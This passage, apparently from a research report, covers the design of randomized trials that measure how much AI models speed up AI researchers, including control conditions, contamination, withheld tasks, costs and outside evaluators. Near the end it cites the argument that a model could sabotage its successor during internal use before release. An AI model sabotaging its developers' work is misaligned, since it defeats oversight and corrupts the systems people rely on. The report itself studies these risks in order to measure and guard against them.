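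The share of time used in the formula has to come from how people spent their time before they had AI. METR's transcript study describes a researcher who spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at a 4x speedup, and four hours in meetings. It calculates an overall gain of 2.5x, since those eight hours of work would have taken 20 hours without AI. The formula gives only 1.6x for half the time and a 4x speedup. Both calculations are correct, but METR's uses the hours worked with AI, so it measures uplift on new tasks. A developer that put time shares from this month's calendars into the formula would get the wrong answer.

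Computing power also limits the overall speedup. If a project spends half its calendar time waiting for training runs, a 1.67x speedup for the people makes the whole project only 1.25x faster. Researchers can work on other projects while they wait, but those projects also need chips. Chan and colleagues name limited computing power as one factor that could dampen the acceleration of AI research.

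This limit can bias a trial too. Researchers might use the new model to launch three times as many experiments on a cluster that also runs the control tasks. The control tasks would then wait longer for chips, making the model look better than it is. Once everyone had the model, the whole staff would compete for the same chips and some of the gain would disappear. The developer can reduce this bias by giving every task the same computing budget, including the chips that run the AI model itself.

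### Activity grows faster than output

Software companies already have evidence of how far activity can rise without a matching rise in results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier.

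With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. A trial that counted commits could therefore show a gain well above 2x for people whose releases rose by 30%.

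Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. They found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

The researchers attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks such as code review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. A higher elasticity means one input can more easily replace the other, and at 0 the two are needed in fixed proportions. The 1.67x in the coding example assumes an elasticity of 0. If 0.25 applied to a researcher's coding and her other work, the gain in value would be about 1.78x, and with an elasticity of 1 it would be 2.24x. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research.

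*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3, or 2.09x.

Part of that rise came from a company-wide trend. After allowing for the trend and comparing developers with their own earlier output, He and colleagues reached a main estimate of 1.46x. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They consider the firm an unusually favourable setting and treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

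The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase in pull requests didn't come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review became much more common. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The researchers didn't measure what the additional code was worth.

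Neither study randomly assigned AI, and both concern ordinary software, so a developer can't use their ratios to convert its own commit counts into research progress. METR (2026) attempted such a conversion for Anthropic, estimating how much an eightfold rise in code output would increase its researchers' progress. If coding took half their time before AI, a simple model gives an increase of 2.83x (8^0.5). If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

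METR warns that AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function, and that some of it may be barely useful. If half of the eightfold increase is padding, the simple model gives exactly 2x, so whether the company falls above or below a 2x threshold would depend on how wordy its AI's code is.

### What to measure alongside the trial

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D. Five of them are particularly relevant to the choice of outcomes:

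| Metric | What it measures | Main limit | Confidentiality concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI systems and both together | Performance on the same research tasks | Depends on the tasks and on people's skill | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | How much less computing power a given level of performance needs each year | Doesn't identify the cause | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Perceived gains for each kind of work | Subjective | Low |
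| Time tracking | Hours spent on coding, experiments, meetings and checking AI output | Misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Defect tracking | Errors in AI-generated work, and when people found them | Some errors appear late or never | Moderate to high |

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring research progress, but a developer can't randomize it, and it could improve because of better data or larger training runs. Time tracking is less ambitious but more useful for a trial because it supplies the shares of working time that the bottleneck formula needs. Defect tracking can show whether saving time now causes extra work later. Chan and colleagues caution that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, so a low defect count for AI-generated work doesn't prove the work is good.

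Checking AI output also takes time, and a trial that measures only the time to a first draft will leave it out. In Sankaran and Banerjee's research sprint, three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. All three reported too little time to take in the tools' output. Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one result outright and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. A separate AI pipeline completed a draft paper with no human help during the session.

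The sprint can't show that AI made the research worse. Nobody scored the papers, and there was no control group, so the 100-minute deadline might have caused the same problems without AI. The decisions may also seem to be missing only because the observers couldn't keep up. Sankaran and Banerjee present the sprint as a source of hypotheses, and it gives a developer a reason to count colleagues' checking time as well as the researcher's own.

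### Secrecy instead of dangerous knowledge

AI researchers doing their normal work don't need biology's precautions against spreading dangerous knowledge, but that work contains trade secrets. A task description may reveal what the next model will look like, and a blinded grader needs to know enough to judge the result. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check how realistic they were, but it would also reveal to competitors what the company is working on. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measurements only with auditors or government officials, or combining them across the industry.

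Secrecy already makes uplift studies hard to evaluate. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published because of proprietary or security concerns. One expert complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the test was a planning exercise or multiple choice. A developer could publish those details for its own trial without giving away its research. It could also list the types of task, how long the tasks were forecast to take, and the grading rules. Outside evaluators could then inspect a random sample of the actual work under a confidentiality agreement.

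### Tasks and outcomes for the forty researchers

In the hypothetical trial, each researcher chooses four tasks from work that the team has already planned and would do without the new model. This excludes tasks that are worth doing only because the model reduces the effort they take. The trial therefore measures something close to uplift on old tasks, which is a cautious estimate of the gain in value.

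The researcher has one pair of engineering tasks, such as speeding up a data-loading program, and one pair of small experiments that she has to design, run and interpret. Each task should take her four to 16 hours without the new model and fit within a fixed computing budget. Before the coin flip, she writes down what she will deliver and the milestones on the way, and a colleague confirms that someone else could check them.

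The primary outcome is the hours a researcher actively works on a task until a reviewer accepts the result. The reviewer applies the standard agreed beforehand and isn't told whether the researcher used the new model. These hours include writing instructions for the model, checking its output and making corrections after review. They exclude time the researcher spends on something else while an agent or a training run is going in the background. Some programmers in METR's late-2025 trial found that time hard to report, so software should log activity and let researchers add time they spent thinking elsewhere.

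The developer also records several secondary outcomes:

- elapsed time from start to acceptance
- computing power used, including by the model
- the reviewer's hours
- the time at which the researcher reached each milestone
- a quality score from a second blinded grader, with a page limit for written results
- defects that colleagues find in the following 60 days

If a researcher has spent three times the forecast without finishing, she stops, and the milestones show how far she got.

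Splitting the tasks into two kinds reduces precision for each. With 80 engineering tasks and 80 experiments, and the same allowances as before for unfinished tasks and differences between people, the trial could detect a speedup of about 1.9x or more within either kind. It could show that the model greatly speeds up engineering and does nothing for experiments, but it could not measure smaller differences.

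The developer should also track how the forty researchers spend their time when they work without the new model. Suppose the trial finds a 3x speedup for engineering and 1.5x for experiments, and researchers normally spend equal time on each. Together, the two would go twice as fast. If engineering and experiments take up only three quarters of the working week and the model doesn't help with the rest, the overall speedup is 1/(0.25 + 0.75/2), or 1.6x.

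## Choosing what the control group may use

When one of the forty researchers does a task without the new model, she could work by hand or with the company's previous model. Suppose the task takes her eight hours by hand, five with the previous model and four with the new one. The new model's speedup is 2x over working by hand but only 1.25x over the previous model. Both figures are correct, so the developer has to choose which comparison its safety decision depends on.

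### Why biology trials allowed only the internet

Nearly all the biology trials gave their control groups the internet but no language model, because the experimenters wanted to know whether a model makes an attack easier than it already was. Anyone planning an attack in 2023 could use search engines and read scientific papers, so a model that only repeated those sources added nothing. A control group without the internet would have made such a model look dangerous.

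The rule was also fairly easy to enforce in a short trial. OpenAI relied on the threat of disqualification and, for the experts, a proctor. Active Site had to keep its control group away from AI for eight weeks. It could block AI sites on its network and on the laptops it supplied, but it couldn't supervise what people did at home. Four of the 76 people in the control group reported some AI use.

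Contamination at that rate has little effect on the estimate. If those four people got the full benefit of a model, the study would measure a true success ratio of 1.42 as about 1.39. It is unknown how many others used AI without reporting it.

An AI developer can't simply copy this control condition. Its researchers already use other models all day, so a search engine isn't their realistic alternative to the new one. "No AI" has also become harder to define. One trial practitioner told Paskov and colleagues in an interview that the control group always has some technology, and that some of it "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". For example, programmers had autocomplete long before GitHub Copilot, and a trial has to state whether the control group keeps autocomplete.

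### Moving reference points

In 16 interviews that Paskov and colleagues held in July and August 2025, practitioners described control groups that had only web search, and others that had alternative software or access to human experts. They wanted researchers to name the tool or way of working that the AI replaces, and to choose that comparison to fit the threshold the result will inform.

That choice gets harder as the alternatives improve. If each new model is compared with the best one already available, each trial may show only a small gain, even though people can do far more with AI than they could a few years earlier. One interviewee compared this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Trials that keep using an internet-only control group will show the large gain, but that group no longer reflects the tools people already have.

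Both comparisons are useful in studies of biological weapons uplift. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much more it would help attackers than the models they can already get, while a government setting its biosecurity budget needs to know how much easier attacks have become in total.

Self-reports from technical workers show how much the reference point can matter. In METR's early 2026 survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3x as valuable in March 2025 and 2x as valuable in March 2026, both compared with having no AI. Those answers imply a gain of only about 1.5x over the previous year's tools. The estimates may well be too high, but even with accurate ones, a company that compared each year's tools only with the previous year's would never measure the full gain over having no AI.

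### Contamination and spillover

Contamination is a bigger risk in AI trials than in drug trials. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed that patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot.

Spillover occurs when AI affects the control group indirectly, for example when colleagues share code or pass on an approach they got from a model. It is harder to police than cheating because nobody has to break a rule. Both problems get worse as a trial becomes more realistic, because people who work together for months have more opportunities to cheat and to help each other than strangers who spend an afternoon in a supervised room.

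The practitioners suggested several precautions:

- giving the control group restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network
- scheduling the groups at different times, or recruiting people who don't work together
- monitoring the control group's use of AI
- offering an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay or facing any other penalty

They also recommended giving people a reason to comply instead of relying only on detection. This can conflict with realism, because a bonus for good results imitates the pressure of real work but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

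Some of the practitioners would exclude data from people who broke the rules. An AI developer should be careful about doing this, because researchers are most likely to turn to a forbidden model when a task is going badly. Excluding those tasks would leave the control group with the ones that went well, so the group would look faster than it is and the trial would understate the speedup.

It is safer to keep every task in the group the coin flip assigned it to and to record how often researchers broke the rule. Suppose the new model doubles their speed, but they also use it for 30% of the control tasks. The trial will measure a speedup of 2^0.7, or about 1.6x. If the developer knows about the 30%, it can divide the logarithm of the measured speedup by 0.7 to recover the 2x estimate. This correction assumes that the model helped as much on those tasks as on the others.

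### METR's trial with 57 programmers

Enforcement can't help if people refuse to join the control group. METR discovered this after its trial with 16 programmers, in which early-2025 AI tools slowed people down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools.

Ten programmers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. The newcomers came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR again randomized individual tasks, this time more than 800 from 143 code repositories.

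| Group | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result is statistically significant by itself. The change between the first trial and the returning programmers' results in the second is clearer. If chance errors in the two trials were independent, the change is about 2.3 standard errors, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But six of the original 16 programmers did not return, and they may have differed from those who did. METR (2026) regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much the effect of AI had grown.

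METR's main concern was that the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI mattered most. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided entering tasks that they guessed would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, a 10x speedup.

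METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes that the cut contributed to the problem, but that programmers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Because METR paid by the hour, the programmer would have earned $1,000 for doing that 20-hour task without AI and $100 for doing it in two hours with AI. Evidently the extra money didn't make up for the extra 18 hours. It is unclear whether $150 an hour would have, since METR changed the pay and the tools at the same time.

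Some programmers also entered tasks but didn't finish them when they had to work without AI. One finished none of the AI-free tasks. If people mostly gave up on the slowest tasks, the AI-free tasks they did finish would be unusually quick, making AI look less helpful than it was.

The recorded times were also ambiguous, because some programmers moved on to an unrelated task while they waited for an agent to finish. Suppose a task takes eight hours by hand. With an agent, it takes five hours from start to finish, but the programmer works on it for only two. The speedup is 1.6x if she records five hours and 4x if she records two. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing tasks, but it would get worse as people run more agents at once.

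### How much withheld tasks can hide

Suppose a researcher's tasks would take 40 hours a week without AI. Tasks that account for 12 of those hours go four times as fast with AI and take three hours. The remaining 28 hours of tasks go only 1.1x as fast and take about 25.5 hours. With AI, everything takes about 28.5 hours, so the true speedup is about 1.4x. If she keeps all the tasks with a 4x speedup out of the trial, it will measure 1.1x.

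In general, if withheld tasks account for a share w of the time that all the work would take without AI:

true speedup = 1 / (w / speedup on withheld tasks + (1 − w) / measured speedup)

With the same speedups of 4x on the work she withholds and 1.1x on the rest, her true overall speedup would be about 1.2x if she withheld 10% of her work and 1.7x if she withheld half. But nobody measures the 4x speedup, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

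The share of work that researchers withheld, w, is easier to find out, and it limits how far the trial can underestimate the speedup. Even if AI did all the withheld tasks instantly, the true speedup could not exceed the measured speedup divided by 1 − w. For a measured speedup of 1.1x and a w of 30%, that limit is 1.57x. Leaving aside chance error, a developer with those results could conclude that the true speedup was below 2x without knowing anything else about the withheld tasks. With the same measured speedup, the developer could not draw that conclusion if researchers had withheld at least 45% of their work.

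METR's figure of 30% to 50% can't be used this way, because it is a share of programmers and doesn't measure how many hours of work they withheld. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and programmers was missing, which limits the bias, but that the missing programmers probably included the most active AI users. An AI developer could ask its volunteers to list all their suitable tasks with forecast times and mark the ones they refuse to enter. This would take each person a few minutes.

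### An older model instead of no AI

METR considered several ways to fix its design. People might agree to work without AI if experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Assigning fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing which tasks to include.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that combined a fixed task with a more tolerable control condition. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data). Participants were assigned at random to use either the newer Claude Fable 5 or, as the control, the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

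This design avoids most of the problems in the 57-programmer trial. Everyone had a capable model, and nobody could withhold the task. Everyone also had the same amount of time, so METR could compare how far people got even if they didn't finish.

The pilot covered only one task, and that task was unusually convenient because a script's running time is a single number that a model can check itself. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less internal review than its full posts.

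Fable 5's 1.8x speedup is also relative to Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5x as fast at this task as they were without AI, the total speedup would be 2.7x. If it had slowed them to 0.84x, as early-2025 tools did with METR's first group of programmers, the total would be about 1.5x.

### Five possible controls

| Control condition | Question | Main difficulty |
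|---|---|---|
| No AI | How much does AI as a whole speed up researchers? | Researchers withhold tasks and are out of practice |
| Previous model | What does the new model add to what staff already have? | Small gains can add up unnoticed |
| Frozen public model | How much faster are researchers than with the tools of a fixed date? | The old model becomes less and less acceptable to staff |
| Capped AI use | What does heavy use add to light use? | Light use may already give most of the benefit |
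| Staggered access | How does a researcher's whole output change when she gets the model? | Few independent units, and colleagues share work |

A control group with **no AI** is the natural choice when a threshold is defined by how much acceleration AI causes. But unlike a researcher in 2022, one who loses her AI tools for a day is out of practice at working without them, and she may have to read AI-written code in a team that has organized its work around agents. This makes AI look more useful than it is, while withheld tasks make it look less useful, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

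Paying people enough to accept this control would be expensive. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for one month. The figure is only a rough guide, partly because employers rather than workers get most of the benefit of AI at work.

The control group could use **the previous model**, which researchers already know and can work with comfortably. Contamination is also much easier to prevent, because researchers can't get the newer, unreleased model outside the company, and the company can switch off their access to it during control tasks.

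The weakness of this control appears over several releases. Suppose each of four successive models makes researchers 1.2x as fast as the one before. The total speedup is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 2.1x, but each trial measures only one 1.2x step. With the standard error of 0.17 from the forty-researcher design, a trial has only about a 19% chance of finding a statistically significant speedup when the true one is 1.2x. The company could therefore pass a 2x threshold even though all four trials were inconclusive.

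Multiplying the four estimates recovers the total but also accumulates their errors. The standard error doubles to 0.34, so the 95% confidence interval around 2.1x would run from about 1.1x to 4x. The multiplication also requires the mix of tasks to stay the same from trial to trial, which is doubtful when researchers choose tasks to suit their tools.

The company could instead give the control group the same frozen public model in every trial for the next few years. In the same example, the fourth trial would compare the newest model directly with the starting point. It would have about a 99% chance of detecting the 2.1x uplift, with no more tasks than before. Outsiders could also understand the result more easily, because they could try the reference model themselves.

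The company has to be able to keep the reference model unchanged. It can do this with its own models or with one whose weights anyone can download, but not with a competitor's online service. Volunteers will also find the comparison less attractive every year. Once the reference model is far behind what they are used to, they will start withholding tasks again, as METR's programmers did.

**Capped use.** The control group could use the new model, but only for a fixed number of requests per task, such as 20. Researchers might accept this more readily than a complete ban. If a task takes eight hours without the model, four with 20 requests and three with unlimited use, the trial would measure a 1.33x speedup, although the model's total speedup is 2.67x. This comparison is useful to a company deciding how much AI computing power to give each researcher. It is little help in judging whether the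 model has reached a safety threshold unless the company also knows how much the first 20 requests helped.

Companies often introduce a new model gradually because they don't have enough chips to serve everyone at once. They could randomize the order in which staff get access, then compare those who have the model with those still waiting. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considered phased introductions an underused opportunity, since they add little burden when access would be staggered anyway.

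If the company gives teams the model at different times, nobody has to give up a tool permanently. The comparison also covers all of a person's work, so researchers can't leave out tasks they would rather not enter. But the order in which teams get the model has to be random. If the teams with the most urgent projects get it first, they may work faster for reasons other than the model.

Staggered access also gives much less precise results than assigning tasks, because the company would have to randomize whole teams to limit spillover. Even with 60 teams completing one project each, the minimum detectable speedup would be about 2.1x, under the same assumptions about variation as before. And the comparison ends when the last team gets access, possibly before many projects have finished.

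### Comparing a company with its own past

A company could also do without a control group and compare its current progress with its earlier progress. METR did this in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, summarized in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models grew at about 1.9x their earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI.

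This comes very close to Anthropic's own test for a sustained 2x acceleration, and it measures the progress of the whole company instead of single tasks. The uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that it would not be surprised by a true acceleration closer to 1.3x or 3x, and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Without random assignment, the share that AI caused is a matter of judgement. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

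Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025, so the 1.9x figure leaves out whatever AI was contributing by then. According to The Indian Express, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The two figures could differ widely even if both were accurate, because they use different baselines and the staff were describing their own work rather than the company's progress. Some of the gap is probably exaggeration, given how far METR's programmers misjudged their own speed.

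### The control for the forty researchers

The developer in the hypothetical trial should use a frozen public model as its control. It picks the best model it had released a year before the trial and keeps that version as the reference for later trials. For each pair of tasks, the coin flip decides which task the researcher does with the new model and which with the reference model. Both models come with the same agent software and access to internal code and documents. The researcher may use ordinary search and autocomplete for either task, but no other language model.

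A 2x speedup over the reference model would mean that AI as a whole at least doubles researchers' speed on these tasks, unless the reference model makes them slower than working by hand. A 1.5x speedup would be harder to interpret, because the total could still reach 2x if the reference model itself gives a speedup of about 1.33x or more. The developer should therefore measure the reference model's speedup in a separate, well-paid experiment with fixed tasks, in which some researchers use the reference model and others use no AI. It would only have to do this once, not for every new model.

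Before randomization, each researcher lists the planned tasks that meet the trial's requirements, forecasts how long each would take with the reference model, and marks any she is unwilling to do with that model. She chooses her four tasks from the rest. The marked tasks' share of the forecast hours replaces w in the formula above, and the developer publishes this share alongside the speedup. The developer should also count how many people it invited and how many refused, because the share covers only the tasks of those who agreed to take part.

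During a control task, the company switches off the researcher's access to the new model and logs which models her account uses. She could still ask a colleague to run a request for her, so the company also asks about this at the end, under an amnesty. Researchers do the trial as part of their normal working hours, and managers extend their deadlines by the time the control tasks are likely to add. Otherwise, the volunteers would have to make up the time in the evenings, which would give them a good reason to cheat or to leave the slow tasks unfinished.

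The reference model has become too old when researchers mark more than about a fifth of their forecast hours as unacceptable. The developer then chooses a newer one and runs one trial comparing the two, so it can still link new results to old ones. Linking results once adds much less error than linking them four times. If each of the two trials has a standard error of 0.17, their combined standard error is 0.24, and the interval around a total speedup of 2.1x would run from about 1.3x to 3.3x.

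## Giving the model a fair test before release

A well-controlled trial with forty researchers could still understate the speedup from a new model, because they might get less out of it than they would a few months later. Several biology trials similarly limited what participants could get out of their models, sometimes on purpose. An AI developer with enough time can avoid most of these trials' problems, but new models come out faster than anyone has yet managed to run a large trial.

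### Refusals, missing tools and unused features

Refusals limited what people could get from one of RAND's two models and from the standard GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its students. OpenAI's biologists had a research-only version. OpenAI reported that a simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 classified the answers, with 28 refusals or errors among the students and 17 among the biologists. Both counts include some technical faults.

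Removing the refusals may also have changed the model in other ways. In a small sample of conversations, the research-only version wrote longer lists, quoted more statistics and cited more web addresses, some of which it had made up. A developer that tests a special version of a model can't be sure that the result applies to the version its staff will use.

The lack of tools may have disadvantaged OpenAI's participants somewhat, but it would ruin a trial in AI R&D, where much of a model's value comes from running code, reading the error messages and trying again.

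People also ignore features they do have. Before assigning participants to groups, Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, which included exercises on showing images to a model. Even so, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words) per person.

Participants who used the model more were not clearly better at keeping cells alive, so we can't conclude that light users missed out. Hong and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), which is consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. People whose cells keep dying may also ask a model more questions, which would hide a benefit. Hong and colleagues didn't randomly assign the amount of use or training, so the trial can't show how much participants would have gained from better training.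 They suggest stronger and more frequent training in future.

### Today's speedup and next year's

One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often confuse how well users perform a task with AI today with how well they would perform it after the model had launched and they had spent a few years getting much better at using AI. Trials measure current performance, but safety decisions often depend on that later performance. Another interviewee, from an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

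Frontier AI researchers are experienced at using AI, but each new model makes some of that experience out of date. A researcher who has learned not to trust AI with the data-loading program will keep editing it herself, even if the new model could do it well. Suppose a task takes her eight hours with the reference model and would take four with the new one once she knew its strengths. If she spends an extra hour per task learning them, the trial will measure a speedup of 1.6x instead of 2x. The trial could also overstate the speedup if she hasn't used the year-old reference model for months and has become slow with it.

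She also has to learn to manage several agents. OpenAI's research organisation was already running about three agent-workdays per human workday in August 2026, so a trial that allowed one agent at a time would test an outdated way of working. Suppose she runs four agents on a task and each needs half an hour of her attention. If she needs another ten minutes per agent to remember what it was doing, her total time rises from two hours to 2 hours 40 minutes. With practice, she may write better instructions and lose less time switching between agents.

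A developer whose decision will stand for six months needs to know the highest speedup its researchers will reach in that time. If the speedup is 1.6x in the first month and 2.2x in the sixth, a trial in the first month will place the model below a 2x threshold that it later crosses.

The forty-researcher trial is too small to measure this learning as it happens. Comparing each researcher's first two tasks with her last two would reveal a change only if the speedup more than doubled in between. Repeating the trial with the same people three months later would be more sensitive, but it would have only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 2x to 3x. The repeat would still be worthwhile because it would update the speedup estimate and include any better tools the company had built around the model by then.

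### Conditions to fix in advance

Each condition below can push the result in either direction.

| Condition | The trial understates the speedup if | The trial overstates it if |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers never try the model's main features | They get coaching that other staff won't get |
| Tools and permissions | Agents can't run code or read internal documents | Agents skip security checks that normally apply |
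| Computing budget | Usage limits keep interrupting the agents | Forty people share capacity meant for everyone |
| Practice | The new model is unfamiliar | The reference model has become unfamiliar |
| Model version | The test version refuses requests that the staff version would accept | The test version lacks safeguards that will slow staff down |

A trial can easily give participants too much computing power. If only 40 of a company's 1,000 researchers can use the new model, each could have 25 times the computing power they would get after a general launch. A researcher could then have dozens of agents try the same problem and keep the best answer. A limit based on each researcher's share after launch would make the trial more realistic.

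Models can also change during a trial. Active Site's model group gained access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of its 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. This kept the trial closer to what people could use at the time, but the result applies to a changing set of models. Adding models openly is still better than having a model change without the researchers knowing. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun refusing far more requests, although its name had not changed. The old version was no longer available.

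If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between the groups can remain fair, but the result will be an average over two versions of the model. Suppose the model makes researchers 1.5x as fast before the update and 2.5x as fast afterwards. If half of the tasks fall on each side of the update, the trial will measure a speedup of about 1.9x.

A developer can freeze its own model, while outside experimenters have to ask a provider to keep a fixed version available. The developer should also freeze the agent software, the standing instructions and the safety filters. If it has to fix a security problem during the trial, it can apply the fix to both conditions on the same day and report results from before and after the fix. It should save any newer model for the next trial.

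### What Active Site's trial cost

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, wrote in a February 2026 post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year. AI companies launched four frontier models while it was running. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so no trial of this kind could finish in time.

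Righetti considers good staff scarcer than money, especially people who can run a large operation smoothly. For comparison, two biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and most benchmarks of this kind lose much of their value within months as models overtake the experts. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so he expects that testing an additional model would be straightforward once the participants are in place. However, dividing the participants among more models would make the results less precise. Splitting Active Site's 77 model users between two models would have left about 38 for each, in a trial that already had too few successes.

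He proposes that developers keep running benchmarks on every model, while a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year, tests whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models appeared.

The proposal makes good use of expensive trials, and Active Site's result supports it, because the benchmarks had led most experts to expect more uplift than the trial found. But two trials a year provide only two data points a year on how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and that relationship could change before anyone had enough data to estimate it.

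An AI developer could run its own series more cheaply. If a researcher's time costs the company $500 an hour, the roughly 320 extra hours that the forty researchers spend on control tasks would cost $160,000, less than a tenth of Active Site's budget. Practice and administration would add to this, but the company could reuse the reference model, the logging software and the grading rules each time.

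A continuous trial would also be practical, since the participants already work for the developer. If ten researchers took part each month, the developer would have its 160 tasks after four months. But one month's 40 tasks would reliably detect only a speedup of about 2.6x or more. A developer that replaced its internal model every month or two would have to combine results from several models to get a useful estimate.

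### Can a company undo faster research?

Righetti's proposal depends on release decisions being meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds that a released model helps attackers more than expected, the developer can still tighten its safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He considers that risk unacceptable when the developer can't take a release back, when too much is at stake before the next trial, or when that trial is too far away. For example, a developer can't take back a model whose weights anyone can download.

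AI models can start accelerating research before they are released, so a trial timed to a public launch would miss months of internal use. The Indian Express, in its account of METR's investigation, reported that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased. The company finished training three of them between July and October 2026. A recent Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.7x. METR estimated 1.9x because it included new models that the company had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

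Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about sabotage. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out that a model could sabotage its successor while only employees have access to the first model. Testing the final version just before launch is too late to prevent that.

A company can switch off its researchers' access to a model in minutes, so internal use is in one sense easier to reverse than a public release. But the company can't undo the work they have already done with it. Suppose a model doubles the pace of research, and a trial shows this six months after staff start using it. By then the company has done research that would otherwise have taken a year. If it withdraws the model, it still has the extra discoveries and code, and perhaps a successor trained with them.

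The company can still decide whether to train the next model, give it to staff or release it. Postponing those steps would give safety work time to catch up. Righetti's condition can therefore hold for research acceleration if the company gets the trial's result before making those decisions and is willing to wait.

A trial every six months will often be too late for this. A company that finishes models as quickly as Anthropic did could train several between trials. At 1.9x its former pace, it would also make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in about eleven. The six-month series is still useful for checking benchmarks, but a developer close to a threshold also needs a result before it gives a powerful new model to all its researchers.

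### Outside evaluators since September 2026

The developer could run the trial fastest by itself, because its managers know the work and already control the computers. But they may also want a particular result, and could stop the trial early or choose the analysis that suits them. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for biology trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. For AI R&D, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic pledged in September 2026 could also run the trial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also give outsiders employee-like access.

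Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

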